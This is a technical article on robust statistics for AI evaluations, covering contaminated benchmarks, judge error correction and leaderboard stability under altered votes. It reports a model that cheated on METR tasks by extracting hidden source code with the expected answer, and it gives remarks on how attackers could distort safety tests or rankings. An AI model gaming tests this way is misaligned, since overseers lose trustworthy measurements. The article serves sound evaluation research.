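The loss can be harder to notice with severity grades, because the result still looks plausible. Suppose 970 of 1,000 responses deserve a 1 and the other 30 deserve a 10 because they contain working instructions for a weapon. The mean is 1.27. The median and the 5% trimmed mean are both 1, the same as for a model that never gives a dangerous answer.

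Pooled results are not enough to determine whether the recorded failures are real, so a more sophisticated estimator would not help. Trimming gives the right answer if every recorded failure is a judge error, but a dangerously wrong one if the model really fails on 3% of requests.

Robust averages are still useful for questions about typical behaviour, such as the median severity of responses. For rare failures, it is better to apply the robust estimator to the sources of the items than to individual outcomes. Many tests combine items from several contributors or sub-benchmarks, so the evaluator can calculate a failure rate for each source, counting every failure, and then take the median of those rates. This method never treats a single failure as an outlier, but it does treat a contributor with a 95% failure rate as one if the others have rates of about 10%.

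### The median of group rates

Suppose a test has many groups of 100 items. The true failure rate is 10% in every group, and 10% of the groups are corrupted. The observed rates of the sound groups vary only by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or 3 percentage points. These rates are roughly normally distributed, so the formula for the median's largest bias applies, with group rates in place of individual grades. Under Huber contamination, the median's bias is at most 0.14 × 3, or about 0.4 percentage points.

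Under replacement, the median can move by up to b standard deviations, where Φ(b) = 1/2 + ε. At ε = 10%, b is 0.25 and the largest bias is about 0.8 points. The pooled average of all items can be wrong by 9 points under Huber contamination and 9.5 points under replacement, both close to the 10-point limit for pooled pass-or-fail data.

The next table extends the example to larger groups and a larger corrupted fraction. It shows the largest bias in percentage points.

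| Estimate | Huber, ε = 10% | Replacement, ε = 10% | Huber, ε = 40% | Replacement, ε = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, groups of 100 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Median, groups of 400 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Median, groups of 2,500 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Pooled average, groups of 100 | 9 | 9.5 | 36 | 37 |

These figures come from a normal approximation that treats the group rates as continuous. With 100 items per group, every rate is a whole percentage, so the median usually moves in whole points. In an exact binomial calculation for ε = 10%, Huber contamination can lower the median from 10% to 9% but cannot raise it, while replacement can move it one point in either direction. The error is somewhat larger than under the normal approximation, but still about a tenth of the pooled error.

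The median is also less precise on clean data. With 50 groups of 100 items, its standard error is about 0.53 points, compared with 0.42 for the pooled average. Dropping the highest and lowest tenth of the groups and averaging the rest is a reasonable alternative. Its largest bias under Huber contamination is about 0.6 points, compared with 0.4 for the median, but its variance on clean data is only 6% higher than the pooled average's, compared with 57% higher for the median.

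Skewness is a further source of error. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) studies the median across many computers that train a model together when some of them send false data. Its error bound for the median includes a term of order 1/b, where b is the number of data points per computer, because the median of skewed data differs from the mean. Adding computers does not reduce this term. The bound for the trimmed mean has no such term. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) restates both bounds.

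Skewness matters most when failures are rare. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, about 61% of groups of 100 items contain no failures, so the median is zero and the trimming problem returns. With groups of this size, this happens whenever the true rate is below about 0.7%. At a rate of 0.5%, groups of 1,000 would contain five failures on average, and their median would be informative again.

Existing proofs for the median of group counts cover much larger groups. *Improved Robust Estimation for Erdős-Rényi Graphs* (2025), a paper on random networks, shows that if the expected count is d, the median's error under replacement is at most a constant times ε√d. To keep the proof simple, it assumes an expected count of at least 10,000 and a rate of at most 0.01%, which implies groups of at least 100 million items.

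The approach also assumes that corruption affects entire groups. This is plausible if one contributor's prompts leak or the judge has the wrong settings for one sub-benchmark, but not if items leak at random. If 4% of items leak independently, about 98% of groups of 100 contain at least one leaked item. Almost every group rate is then slightly wrong in the same direction, so the median is wrong by about as much as the pooled average.

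### Learning from untrusted batches

*Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Qiao and Valiant, 2017) introduced the general version of this problem. Its example is a phone keyboard that learns to correct typing errors. Each user supplies too little data to learn from alone, users make different errors, and a few may send false data on purpose.

In Qiao and Valiant's model, each group has at least b items. A fraction ε of the groups can contain anything, even data that an adversary chose after seeing the sound groups. Each sound group is drawn from a distribution within a distance δ of the target distribution. Qiao and Valiant show that the best achievable error is of the order of δ + ε/√b, even with infinitely many groups.

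The improvement by a factor of √b arises because whole groups are harder to fake than single items. An adversary who can alter individual items can make a 10% failure rate look like 11% by changing only 1% of them. An adversary who can alter only whole groups has to match the number of groups with 8 failures, with 9 failures, and so on, that an 11% rate would produce. With groups of 100, this means changing about 13% of the groups.

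Qiao and Valiant prove that no method can do better by constructing two different true rates that produce identical data. With groups of 100 and 10% of them corrupted, the two rates are about 49.65% and 50.35%, so any estimator is wrong by at least 0.35 percentage points for one of them. The median's largest bias at a rate near 50% is 0.7 points, twice this minimum.

Their own method for a single rate uses more of the data than the median does. It records what share of the groups has 0 failures, 1 failure, and so on up to b. It then searches for a failure rate that could have produced these shares if about a fraction ε of the groups were false. For ε below 1/900, the error is provably at most 3δ + 60ε/√b. The second term shrinks as groups get larger, but with δ = 0 the bound is smaller than ε only if groups have more than 3,600 items. For groups of 100, it is weaker than the pooled bound.

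The method could also be used to estimate the whole distribution of severity grades. Qiao and Valiant estimate the probability of every possible set of outcomes and then look for a distribution that fits all the estimates. Ten grades have 1,024 such sets, which a computer can handle easily, so an evaluator could estimate the share of responses graded 9 or 10 without trimming any of them. With 200 kinds of outcome, there are far too many sets to compute.

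*Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2019) removed this obstacle with an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of outcomes. The algorithm compares each group with the median of all groups and gives it a corruption score if the difference is too large to be chance. It then deletes groups at random, favoring those with higher scores. In the theoretical analysis, each deleted group has at least a 95% chance of being corrupted.

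Tests of the algorithm used synthetic data with up to 49% of the groups corrupted. With 40% corrupted, it was nearly as accurate as a method that was given the list of groups to ignore. Corrupted groups did the most damage at an intermediate distance from the truth, because the algorithm easily detected distant ones and very close ones did little harm. An attacker who wanted to distort a safety test would therefore do better to submit items with a moderately unusual failure rate than an extreme one.

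In the same month, Sitan Chen, Jerry Li and Ankur Moitra published a different algorithm in *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019). According to Jain and Orlitsky, it needs much more data and computing time. A follow-up, *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020), applies the idea to crowdsourcing, where honest contributors may differ slightly from one another.

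The most recent successor, *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (Kamath, Majid and colleagues, 2026), adds privacy protection for each contributor. Its efficient algorithm has an error of order ε√(log(1/ε)/b), slightly above Qiao and Valiant's optimum. Kamath, Majid and colleagues also show that a broad class of efficient algorithms cannot avoid the extra logarithmic factor.

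Sub-benchmarks rarely have equal sizes, so a single very large corrupted group could dominate a weighted average. *Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2022) limits the weight of the largest groups. If up to 10% of 20 groups may be corrupted, the four largest each get the same weight as the fifth largest. The algorithm then calculates a confidence interval for each group, finds the largest set of groups whose intervals all overlap, and averages those groups. Ng and colleagues find that for normally distributed scores, one set of groups with similar sizes can determine almost all of the achievable accuracy, so an evaluator can sometimes ignore most of the data and lose little accuracy.

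### Groups with different true rates

These methods assume that sound groups have nearly the same true failure rate, which is often false for hazard categories. Suppose a test has ten categories of equal size, and a model fails on 1% of requests in eight of them and 25% in the other two. Its average failure rate is 5.8%, but the median of the category rates is 1%. The median doesn't reflect the two categories where the model is dangerous, even though no items are corrupted. In Qiao and Valiant's setting, δ would have to be at least 12 percentage points, so their guarantee would be useless.

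Jain and Orlitsky's algorithm compares the actual variance of the group results with the variance that chance would produce. If chance would make group rates vary by 3 points but they vary by 10, some groups may be corrupted, or the model may really be worse at some kinds of request. The rates alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

An evaluator can avoid mixing categories by collecting items from several contributors in each category. The median of the contributors' rates then gives a robust estimate for each category, and the average of these medians gives an overall rate. Contributors' prompts may still differ in difficulty. If their true rates vary normally around 10% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the total standard deviation for groups of 100 is about 5.8 points, and the largest bias under Huber contamination doubles to 0.8 points. Larger groups can reduce this bias only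 to 0.7 points, because the differences between contributors remain.

Taking medians within categories also leaves fewer groups for each median. Suppose each of the ten categories has nine contributors with 100 items each, and the model fails on 25% of requests in two categories and 1% in the rest. Five corrupted contributors are only 5.6% of the 90, but if they all belong to one of the 25% categories and their items show no failures, that category's median falls to zero. The overall estimate then drops from 5.8% to 3.3%, while the pooled average drops only to 4.4%. The medians are safer than the pooled average only if the limit on ε holds within every category, not just across the whole test.

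## Correcting scores when suspect items can be identified

Sometimes an evaluator can tell which items are probably corrupted, for example because the model recites them or a transcript shows it cheating. The evaluator can then count the flagged items as wrong, drop them, or predict how the model would have done on them without the corruption.

One formula covers all three treatments. If f is the flagged share of the test, u is the score on the unflagged items, and m is the score the model would have had on the flagged items without corruption, the corrected score is

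(1 − f)u + fm.

Counting flagged items as wrong sets m to 0. Dropping them sets m equal to u, and prediction means estimating m from other evidence.

Suppose a model fails on 20 of 1,000 harmful requests, and the evaluator learns that 100 of the requests leaked. The model refused all 100. Dropping the leaked requests raises the failure rate from 2% to 20/900, or 2.2%. But if they were jailbreaks that had defeated earlier models, the model might have failed on 20% of fresh requests like them, and the failure rate across all 1,000 requests would then be 4%.

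The cautious way to score flagged items depends on what the test measures. Counting them as wrong gives the lowest possible score on a capability test, so it is the least cautious choice when the capability is dangerous. On a refusal test, a cautious evaluator would count flagged refusals as failures, which gives 12% in this example.

### Counting leaked items as wrong

In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) checked four public base models for leaked items from 20 capability benchmarks. A base model has been trained to continue text, but not yet to follow instructions or refuse requests. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer.

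Some models went on to write out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced four programming problems in a row, including the misspelling "examble" in one. Qin and colleagues counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the complete question, any answer options and the reference answer. They ignored differences in capitalization and spacing but did not accept paraphrases.

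ERNIE reproduced 427 of the 500 multiple-choice science questions in OpenBookQA (85.4%). Its score fell from 98.6% to 14.2% when Qin and colleagues gave no credit for these leaked questions. The lower score is a lower bound on how ERNIE would have done without the leak, because it counts all 427 questions as wrong. If ERNIE had guessed at random on those questions, which have four options each, and kept its other answers, it would have scored about 36%.

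A score of 14.2% means that ERNIE answered 71 of the 73 unflagged questions correctly, or 97%. The next table shows the same calculation for four more tests, using the published percentages.

| Test | Flagged | ERNIE's original score | Flagged items count as wrong | Flagged items dropped | Other models' original scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science) | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% | 88.4% to 95.8% |
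| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | 86.5% | 71.7% to 85.3% |
| GPQA-Main (graduate science) | 34.6% | 59.2% | 32.8% | 50.2% | 47.5% to 50.9% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 96.3% | 100% | 3.7% | 100% | 76.4% to 98.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 6.9% | 86.9% | 80.6% | 86.5% | 81.1% to 84.7% |

GPQA-Main is the clearest case of an inflated score. ERNIE got about 76% of the leaked questions right but only 50% of the others, and that 50% is close to the other three models' scores on the whole test. On HumanEval, dropping the flagged items leaves only six of 164 problems. ERNIE solved all six, but a model that solves 61% of such problems would also solve all six about one time in twenty, so the 100% score is very weak evidence of ERNIE's ability.

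The choice of treatment also affects which model ranks first. ERNIE had the highest average over the 20 benchmarks, 85.2%, but giving no credit for leaked items reduced its average to 68.6%, the lowest of the models. If the evaluator drops the flagged items instead, ERNIE stays first with about 84%, ahead of MiMo-V2.5 and Hy3-preview at about 80% each and DeepSeek-V4-Flash at about 78%. ERNIE's fall from first to last therefore depends on the assumption that it would have failed every leaked item.

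ERNIE's lead may still be false, because unflagged items may also have leaked. HumanEval+ uses the same problems as HumanEval but tests the solutions more thoroughly. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of its problem statements, but only 6.1% together with the exact reference solution. Dropping the 6.1% leaves about 154 problems, nearly all of which were probably in ERNIE's training data. The search also stopped sooner on some tests, after 256 tokens (short pieces of text) on MMLU compared with 1,024 on OpenBookQA. Qin and colleagues warn that finding no matches does not prove that the training data were clean.

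An item can also be flagged when it hasn't leaked. WinoGrande, a test of common sense, consists of paired sentences that differ in one word, so a model that sees one sentence can write the other without having memorised it. Each of the four models reproduced between 12.6% and 14.4% of this test. Qin and colleagues say that these matches are not evidence of a leak, but still give no credit for them in the averages. The matches account for about a third of the points that DeepSeek and Hy3 lost.

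### Dropping tasks on which the model cheated

Dropping flagged items works badly when they are the most informative. METR, which measures what AI models can do on their own, had this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

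METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which it predicts a model will succeed half the time. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

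Dropping the attempts left no data for several of the suite's few long tasks. METR reported in January 2026 that 31 of its 228 tasks take eight hours or longer. According to the news site The Decoder, only five take at least 16 hours.

The formula for the time horizon shows why long tasks matter so much. In a note from March 2026, METR gives the task length at which a model's predicted success rate is p as

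h(1/p − 1)^(1/β),

where h is the 50% time horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model succeeds on 75% of four-hour tasks. The 50% horizon is then 12 hours if β is 1, 36 hours if β is 0.5, and about 156 hours if β is 0.3. Without results on long tasks, the data do little to rule out the smaller values of β.

METR does not regard any of the three estimates as robust. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but it based this conclusion on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Closing the loopholes and rerunning the affected tasks would be a better remedy, because it would replace an assumption about m with a measurement.

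### Predicting what the model would have done

An evaluator cannot rerun a leaked item, because the model has memorised it. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers prepare for this by deliberately putting some test items into the training data. The developer picks these items at random and records how many copies of each were inserted. The developer can then learn how the model behaves on items it has certainly seen, and use this to judge items whose status is unknown.

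The correction needs two estimates for each item i, the probability cᵢ that the item leaked and the probability mᵢ that the model would have answered correctly without the leak. Wei and colleagues compare four estimators on a test of n items, where yᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Estimator | Formula | Treatment of an item that probably leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | (1/n) Σ yᵢ | Counts it like any other |
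| Dropping | Σ (1 − cᵢ)yᵢ / Σ (1 − cᵢ) | Gives it little weight |
| Imputation | (1/n) Σ mᵢ | Replaces its result with a prediction, as for every item |
| Combined | (1/n) Σ [cᵢmᵢ + (1 − cᵢ)yᵢ] | Relies mostly on the prediction |

For example, suppose the model answers an item correctly, there is an 80% chance that the item leaked, and the model would have had a 30% chance of answering it correctly without a leak. The combined estimator gives the model 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.44 points for this item. If the evaluator knew which items had leaked, the combined estimator would reduce to the formula at the start of this section.

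To measure the errors, Wei and colleagues needed to know what a contaminated model would have scored without contamination. They took this score from the uncontaminated model in each pair of Hubble models. The two models in a pair had the same training, except that the contaminated one also saw items from five benchmarks, with each item randomly assigned to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times.

Wei and colleagues set aside half of the items for calibration and drew simulated tests of 500 items from the rest. In each test, 30% of the items had leaked. They took the results on leaked items from the contaminated model and the results on clean items from its twin, so that leakage was the only source of error to correct. They repeated this 1,000 times for each setting. The next table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in percentage points on MMLU.

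| Which items leaked | Uncorrected | Dropping | Imputation | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, 1 copy | 1.8 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Random items, 16 copies | 6.4 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| Random items, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Easy items, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 7.5 | 15.5 | 11.2 |
| Medium items, 64 or 256 copies | 10.3 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 2.0 |
| Hard items, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 22.3 | 10.5 | 15.4 |

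When hard items leak, dropping them removes the false successes but also makes the remaining test too easy. Suppose that without leakage a model would correctly answer 30 of 150 hard items and 245 of the other 350, for a true score of 55%. If all the hard items leak and the model answers them all correctly, its recorded score is 79%. Dropping them gives 70%, which is 15 points too high. To reach 55%, the evaluator has to include the hard items with a predicted score of 20%.

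The uncorrected error for hard items is 29.2 points, close to the maximum of 30, so the model must have gone from wrong to right on almost all of the leaked items. In refusal tests, if the prompts that models fail to refuse leak most often, dropping the leaked prompts would leave the ones that models easily refuse, and the failure rate would look too low.

When only easy items leak, leaving the score uncorrected works best, because the model would have answered most of these items correctly anyway. Every correction in the table makes the score less accurate, and imputation does especially badly. It predicts the model's results from the confidence of another model, Qwen3 8B, in the correct answer. On MMLU, its average prediction is off by less than one point over all items, but by about 16 points on easy items and 15 on hard ones.

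An evaluator therefore needs to know whether the leaked items are unusually easy or hard. One way to check is to compare scores on the leaked items and the rest for other models that show no sign of having seen the leaked ones. If those models do as well on both, dropping the leaked items is reasonable.

### How reliably detectors find leaked items

The estimates of cᵢ come from detectors that measure how predictable an item's text is to the model, since models usually assign higher probabilities to text they have memorised. Researchers rate a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a random leaked item a higher score than a random clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. Across five benchmarks, Wei and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.57 for items with one copy in the training data, 0.66 to 0.79 for 16 copies, and 0.98 to 1.00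 for 64 or 256 copies.

The leaks that are hardest to detect also distort scores the least. With one copy of each leaked item, the uncorrected error on MMLU was 1.8 points, even though 30% of the test had leaked. That is small for a knowledge score of 60%, but an error of the same size would matter a great deal for a claim that a model fails on 1% of harmful requests.

Dropping suspect items can leave a large error even when the detector has an AUROC of 1.00. On MMLU, the error was 6.4 points when random items leaked in 64 or 256 copies. Removing exactly the leaked items would have left an error of only about 1.5 points, due to chance differences between them and the remaining items. The detector ranked the items correctly, but its probabilities were probably too far from 0 and 1, so leaked items still counted partly toward the score.

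Calibrating a detector takes little data. Wei and colleagues convert its raw scores into probabilities with a two-parameter curve, and ten inserted items were enough to fit it, whereas predicting correct answers took several hundred. A developer may not need to give up any test items for calibration. With heavy leakage, a detector calibrated on inserted Wikipedia passages reduced the error on MMLU from 13.1 points to 5.5, compared with 4.7 for one calibrated on MMLU itself. With 16 copies, however, it raised the error slightly, from 6.4 points to 6.9.

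These results cover only exact copies of knowledge and common-sense questions, in models with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The method also needs the developer's cooperation. But a developer could use the same design with safety prompts to find out whether a leak raises or lowers the failure rate, which the insider-trading experiment left open.

Detectors are less reliable on reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that later training can hide the traces of a leak while the inflated score remains. When the leak happened at the end of training, most detectors did little better than guessing. An evaluator who finds no leaked items in such a model therefore has little evidence that none leaked, and should not set the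 corrupted fraction to zero.

### Finding faulty items from many models' results

An item with a wrong answer key or a broken grader can leave a recognisable pattern in the results of many models. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, look for it with the Rasch model, a standard tool for designing school exams. It gives the probability that model i answers item j correctly as

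1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − zⱼ))),

where θᵢ is the model's ability and zⱼ is the item's difficulty. If the two are equal, the probability is 50%. If ability is two units higher, it is 88%. Truong and colleagues prove that evaluators who treat a model's total score as containing everything the test can show about its ability are implicitly assuming the Rasch model.

Under the Rasch model, more able models have a better chance on every item, so results on different items should never be negatively correlated. If strong models tend to fail an item that weak models pass, the item is suspect. Truong and colleagues calculated each item's average correlation with the other items in its benchmark, for nine benchmarks, and experts examined the 50 most suspicious items in each. In the benchmark with the best result, 42 of the 50 (84%) had real flaws.

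One faulty item in GSM8K asks for the total price of some popsicles and ice cream bars. The grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", so it penalised models that followed the notation in the question. Another comes from AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark with 5,693 items based on regulations and company policies. The prompt asks in heavy slang for a scheming South Asian "bird" who runs a technology company, to test whether a model will write a negative stereotype of a woman. Models that misunderstood the slang and wrote about actual birds got better safety scores.

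The right treatment depends on the flaw. If the grader is at fault, the evaluator can regrade the existing responses, which is better than dropping the item or predicting its result. If the answer key is wrong, the evaluator can correct it. An ambiguous question may have no correct answer to predict, so dropping it makes sense.

The number of items found to be faulty depends on what reviewers look for. An earlier review of GSM8K checked only for ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys, and labelled 88 of 997 items invalid. Truong and colleagues also looked for grading errors. They had OpenAI's o1 model review the first 100 items and then checked its work by hand. About 30 of the 100 were invalid, and 28 of those had grading errors. The model was correct for 98% of the items it labelled invalid.

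Such flaws can greatly change a model's rank. DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from last to second on GSM8K after the earlier review's revision. According to *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, benchmark developers have had mixed reactions to the new method. Most agree tests should be more reliable, but many are reluctant to commit to maintaining them.

This method is harder to apply to safety tests. It relies on variation between models, so it cannot assess a prompt that every model refuses. It also works best with results from 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, and Truong and colleagues had only 41 models for AIR-Bench. If a test measures several traits, even sound items can be negatively correlated. For example, a very cautious model will do well on harmful requests but badly on harmless ones. An evaluator should therefore analyse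 the two sets separately.

The search also tends to find errors that hurt strong models, because these produce negative correlations. But if a judge wrongly passes responses from models that already have good scores, the item looks normal. Correcting only the flagged items could therefore make the best-scoring models look better than they are.

### Correcting for a judge's error rates

An evaluator can correct a failure rate for judge errors without knowing which verdicts are wrong, as long as they know how often the judge errs. The usual terms for this are sensitivity, another name for the judge's true positive rate, and specificity, which is 1 minus its false positive rate. Rearranging the earlier formula for the expected score gives the true rate p from the recorded rate q:

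p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the recorded failure rate is 4%, the specificity is 97% and the sensitivity is 90%. The corrected rate is 0.01/0.87, or about 1.1%. In a test of 1,000 items, roughly 30 of the 40 recorded failures are false alarms.

The next table shows the corrected rate for a recorded rate of 4%. It depends much more on specificity than on sensitivity.

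| Specificity | Sensitivity 80% | Sensitivity 90% | Sensitivity 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Below 0 | Below 0 | Below 0 |
| 96% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 97% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 98% | 2.6% | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| 99% | 3.8% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

A true rate cannot be negative, so a negative estimate means that the judge's specificity is higher than the evaluator assumed, or that the judge happened to raise fewer false alarms than usual on this test.

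To estimate specificity, the evaluator has to have people check many of the judge's verdicts. If they check 200 safe responses, the standard error of the specificity is about 1.2 percentage points, which adds about 1.4 points of uncertainty to a corrected rate of 1.1%. Checking 1,000 safe responses reduces that to about 0.6 points, but the sampling error from a test of 1,000 items adds another 0.7. The upper end of the 95% interval is still about 3%, so the evaluator cannot claim that the true rate is below 2%.

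It is usually better to have people review every response the judge flagged. In the example, this means reading 40 responses instead of 1,000. If 10 of them are unsafe, the confirmed failure rate is 1%, and dividing by the sensitivity of 90% gives 1.1% again. The evaluator no longer needs to know the specificity, and the upper end of the interval falls to about 1.8%. This upper limit optimistically assumes that the sensitivity is known exactly. If the judge flags only half of the unsafe responses, the true rate is about 2%.

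Sensitivity is hard to measure on the test itself because the 960 responses that the judge passed contain only about one missed failure. An evaluator can run the judge on a separate collection of unsafe responses, but the judge may catch more of those if they are more blatant than the ones in the test.

The evaluator must also measure the error rates separately for each model. For the two equally unsafe systems in the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, correcting each score with that system's own error rates changes the expected scores of 46% and 60% to 50% for both. If the evaluator applies the first system's error rates to the second system's score, the corrected rate is 73%, which is further from the true 50% than the uncorrected 60%.

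## Rankings of models when votes or items are altered

Readers often care more about how a model ranks against others than about its score, and small changes in scores can change a ranking. The most detailed research on this concerns leaderboards built from votes. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a user sends a prompt to two anonymous AI models and votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site uses these votes to rank models by which answers people prefer, not by safety, but the same robustness test works for a ranking by failure rate.

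### From votes to scores

The Bradley–Terry model gives each AI model i a score θᵢ and assumes that it beats model j with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))).

This is the Rasch formula from the previous section, with a second AI model in place of the test item. The formula depends only on the differences between scores, so Chatbot Arena fixes one model's score and chooses the others to make the recorded votes as likely as possible. A tie counts as half a win for each model.

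Suppose model A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, B beats C in 70 of 100, and A and C are never compared. The gap is ln(60/40), or 0.41, between A and B and ln(70/30), or 0.85, between B and C. A is therefore 1.25 ahead of C, and the formula predicts that it would win 78% of votes against C. A new vote between B and C would change this prediction even though it doesn't involve A.

### The influence of one vote

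The loss of a vote is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to its outcome, and the fitted scores are those with the smallest total loss. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, give every vote a weight, normally 1, and ask how fast the fitted scores change as one vote's weight increases. The answer is the influence of that vote,

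−H⁻¹g.

Here g is the gradient, the list of slopes of that vote's loss with respect to each score. If the vote was between models i and j, the slope is p − y for i, y − p for j and zero for every other model, where p is the predicted probability that i wins, and y is 1 if i won and 0 if it lost. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. It measures how sharply the total loss rises when the scores move away from their fitted values. More votes make H larger and its inverse H⁻¹ smaller, so each vote moves the scores less. H⁻¹ also spreads a vote's effect to models that took no part in it. The formula has a minus sign because extra weight on a vote moves the scores in the direction that reduces its loss. Removing a vote lowers its weight from 1 to 0, which changes the scores by about +H⁻¹g.

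With only A and B and their 100 votes, the gap between them is the only quantity to estimate, and H is 100 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 24. For a vote that A won, g is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so its influence on the gap is 0.4/24, or about 0.017. For a vote that B won, g is 0.6, so its influence is −0.6/24, or −0.025. B's wins have more influence because they are more surprising. In a more uneven match, where a strong model is expected to win 95% of its votes against a weak one, a loss has 19 times as much influence as a win.

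The approximation is accurate for one vote. It predicts that removing one of A's wins lowers the gap by 0.017, and refitting the scores gives the same answer to three decimal places. It is less accurate when many votes are removed. Adding up the influences of single votes suggests that A would lose its lead after 25 of its wins were removed, but A and B tie after 20 removals and B leads after 21.

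### Searching for the votes that matter

Testing every possible set of votes would take far too long. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) instead estimate each vote's influence on the gap between two models and remove the votes that most support the current order. They then refit the scores to the remaining votes and check whether the order has changed. To test first place, they compare the leader with each rival, starting with the closest. With about 50,000 votes, the check takes less than three minutes on a personal computer.

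Because of the refit, every reversal the search reports is real. But the search can miss smaller sets of votes, for example when several votes have a large effect together but none does alone, so the number it finds is an upper limit on the number needed to reverse the ranking.

The table shows how many votes each team had to remove or reverse to put a different model first.

| Leaderboard | Votes | Removed, Huang and colleagues | Removed, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Reversed, Oyarhoseini and colleagues |
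|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) | 5 (0.009%) | 3 (0.005%) |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 49,938 | 9 (0.02%) | 9 (0.02%) | 6 (0.01%) |
| Vision Arena | About 29,850 | 28 (0.09%) | 50 (0.17%) | 25 (0.08%) |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 (0.17%) | 179 (1.70%) | 12 (0.11%) |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 (2.74%) | 92 (2.74%) | 46 (1.37%) |

The two teams used the same data, so their results differ because they searched differently. On WebDev Arena, where models build web pages, one team's search found a set of removals ten times as large as the other's. A small set of votes that changes the ranking may therefore exist even if a search doesn't find it. On Chatbot Arena, two reversals may be enough to change the leader, rather than three. Reversing a loss helps a model at least as much as removing it, so reversing the two votes that Huang and colleagues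 removed should also change the leader. If so, the claim that the leading model is the best has a breakdown point of at most 0.003%.

The two models that swapped places on Chatbot Arena were both previews of GPT-4. In each of the two decisive votes, one of them lost to a much weaker model. One user asked how to package Python code, and the other wanted ideas for C++ projects. When Huang and colleagues showed the answers to GPT-5.1, it chose the GPT-4 answer both times. The votes may have been careless, or the users may have had unusual tastes.

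Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more stable because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert voters, mostly graduate students. It also compares only six models, so a close race at the top is less likely. Their basketball results suggest that close races matter a great deal. Removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games was enough to swap the top two teams, even though game results, unlike votes, do not depend on anyone's taste or attention.

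### Why random removals matter less

Huang and colleagues also removed 1% of the votes at random, 100 times for each dataset. On Chatbot Arena, each trial removed about 575 votes, compared with the two that changed the leader, yet the leader stayed first in 77 of the 100 trials. When they removed 0.1% at random, the leader stayed first 97% of the time. On the other eight datasets, which included MT-Bench and two sports, no random removal of 1% changed the leader.

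Random removals have little effect because the influences of all the votes add up to zero at the fitted scores. In the example with A and B, A's 60 wins each raise the gap by 1/60, and B's 40 wins each lower it by 1/40. A random selection contains votes of both kinds, so their effects mostly cancel, whereas a targeted selection contains only votes that move the gap in the same direction.

If A wins 5,050 of 10,000 votes against B, removing 101 of A's wins puts B ahead, but removing 101 votes at random would do so only if all of them were wins for A. Careless voting unrelated to which models are competing is therefore a much smaller threat to a ranking than an organised campaign or a bias among voters for one model's style.

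### Near-ties and confidence intervals

With two models, the fraction of votes an adversary must reverse to create a tie is the leader's share of the votes minus one half. It is 10% if the leader wins 60% of votes, and 0.5% if it wins 50.5%. Collecting more votes does not raise these fractions. Huang and colleagues found that removing two votes from Chatbot Arena changed the leader. When they first deleted every vote involving the second-placed model, it took 38 removals. Without the models in second to fifth place, it took 63, which was still only 0.1% of the votes.

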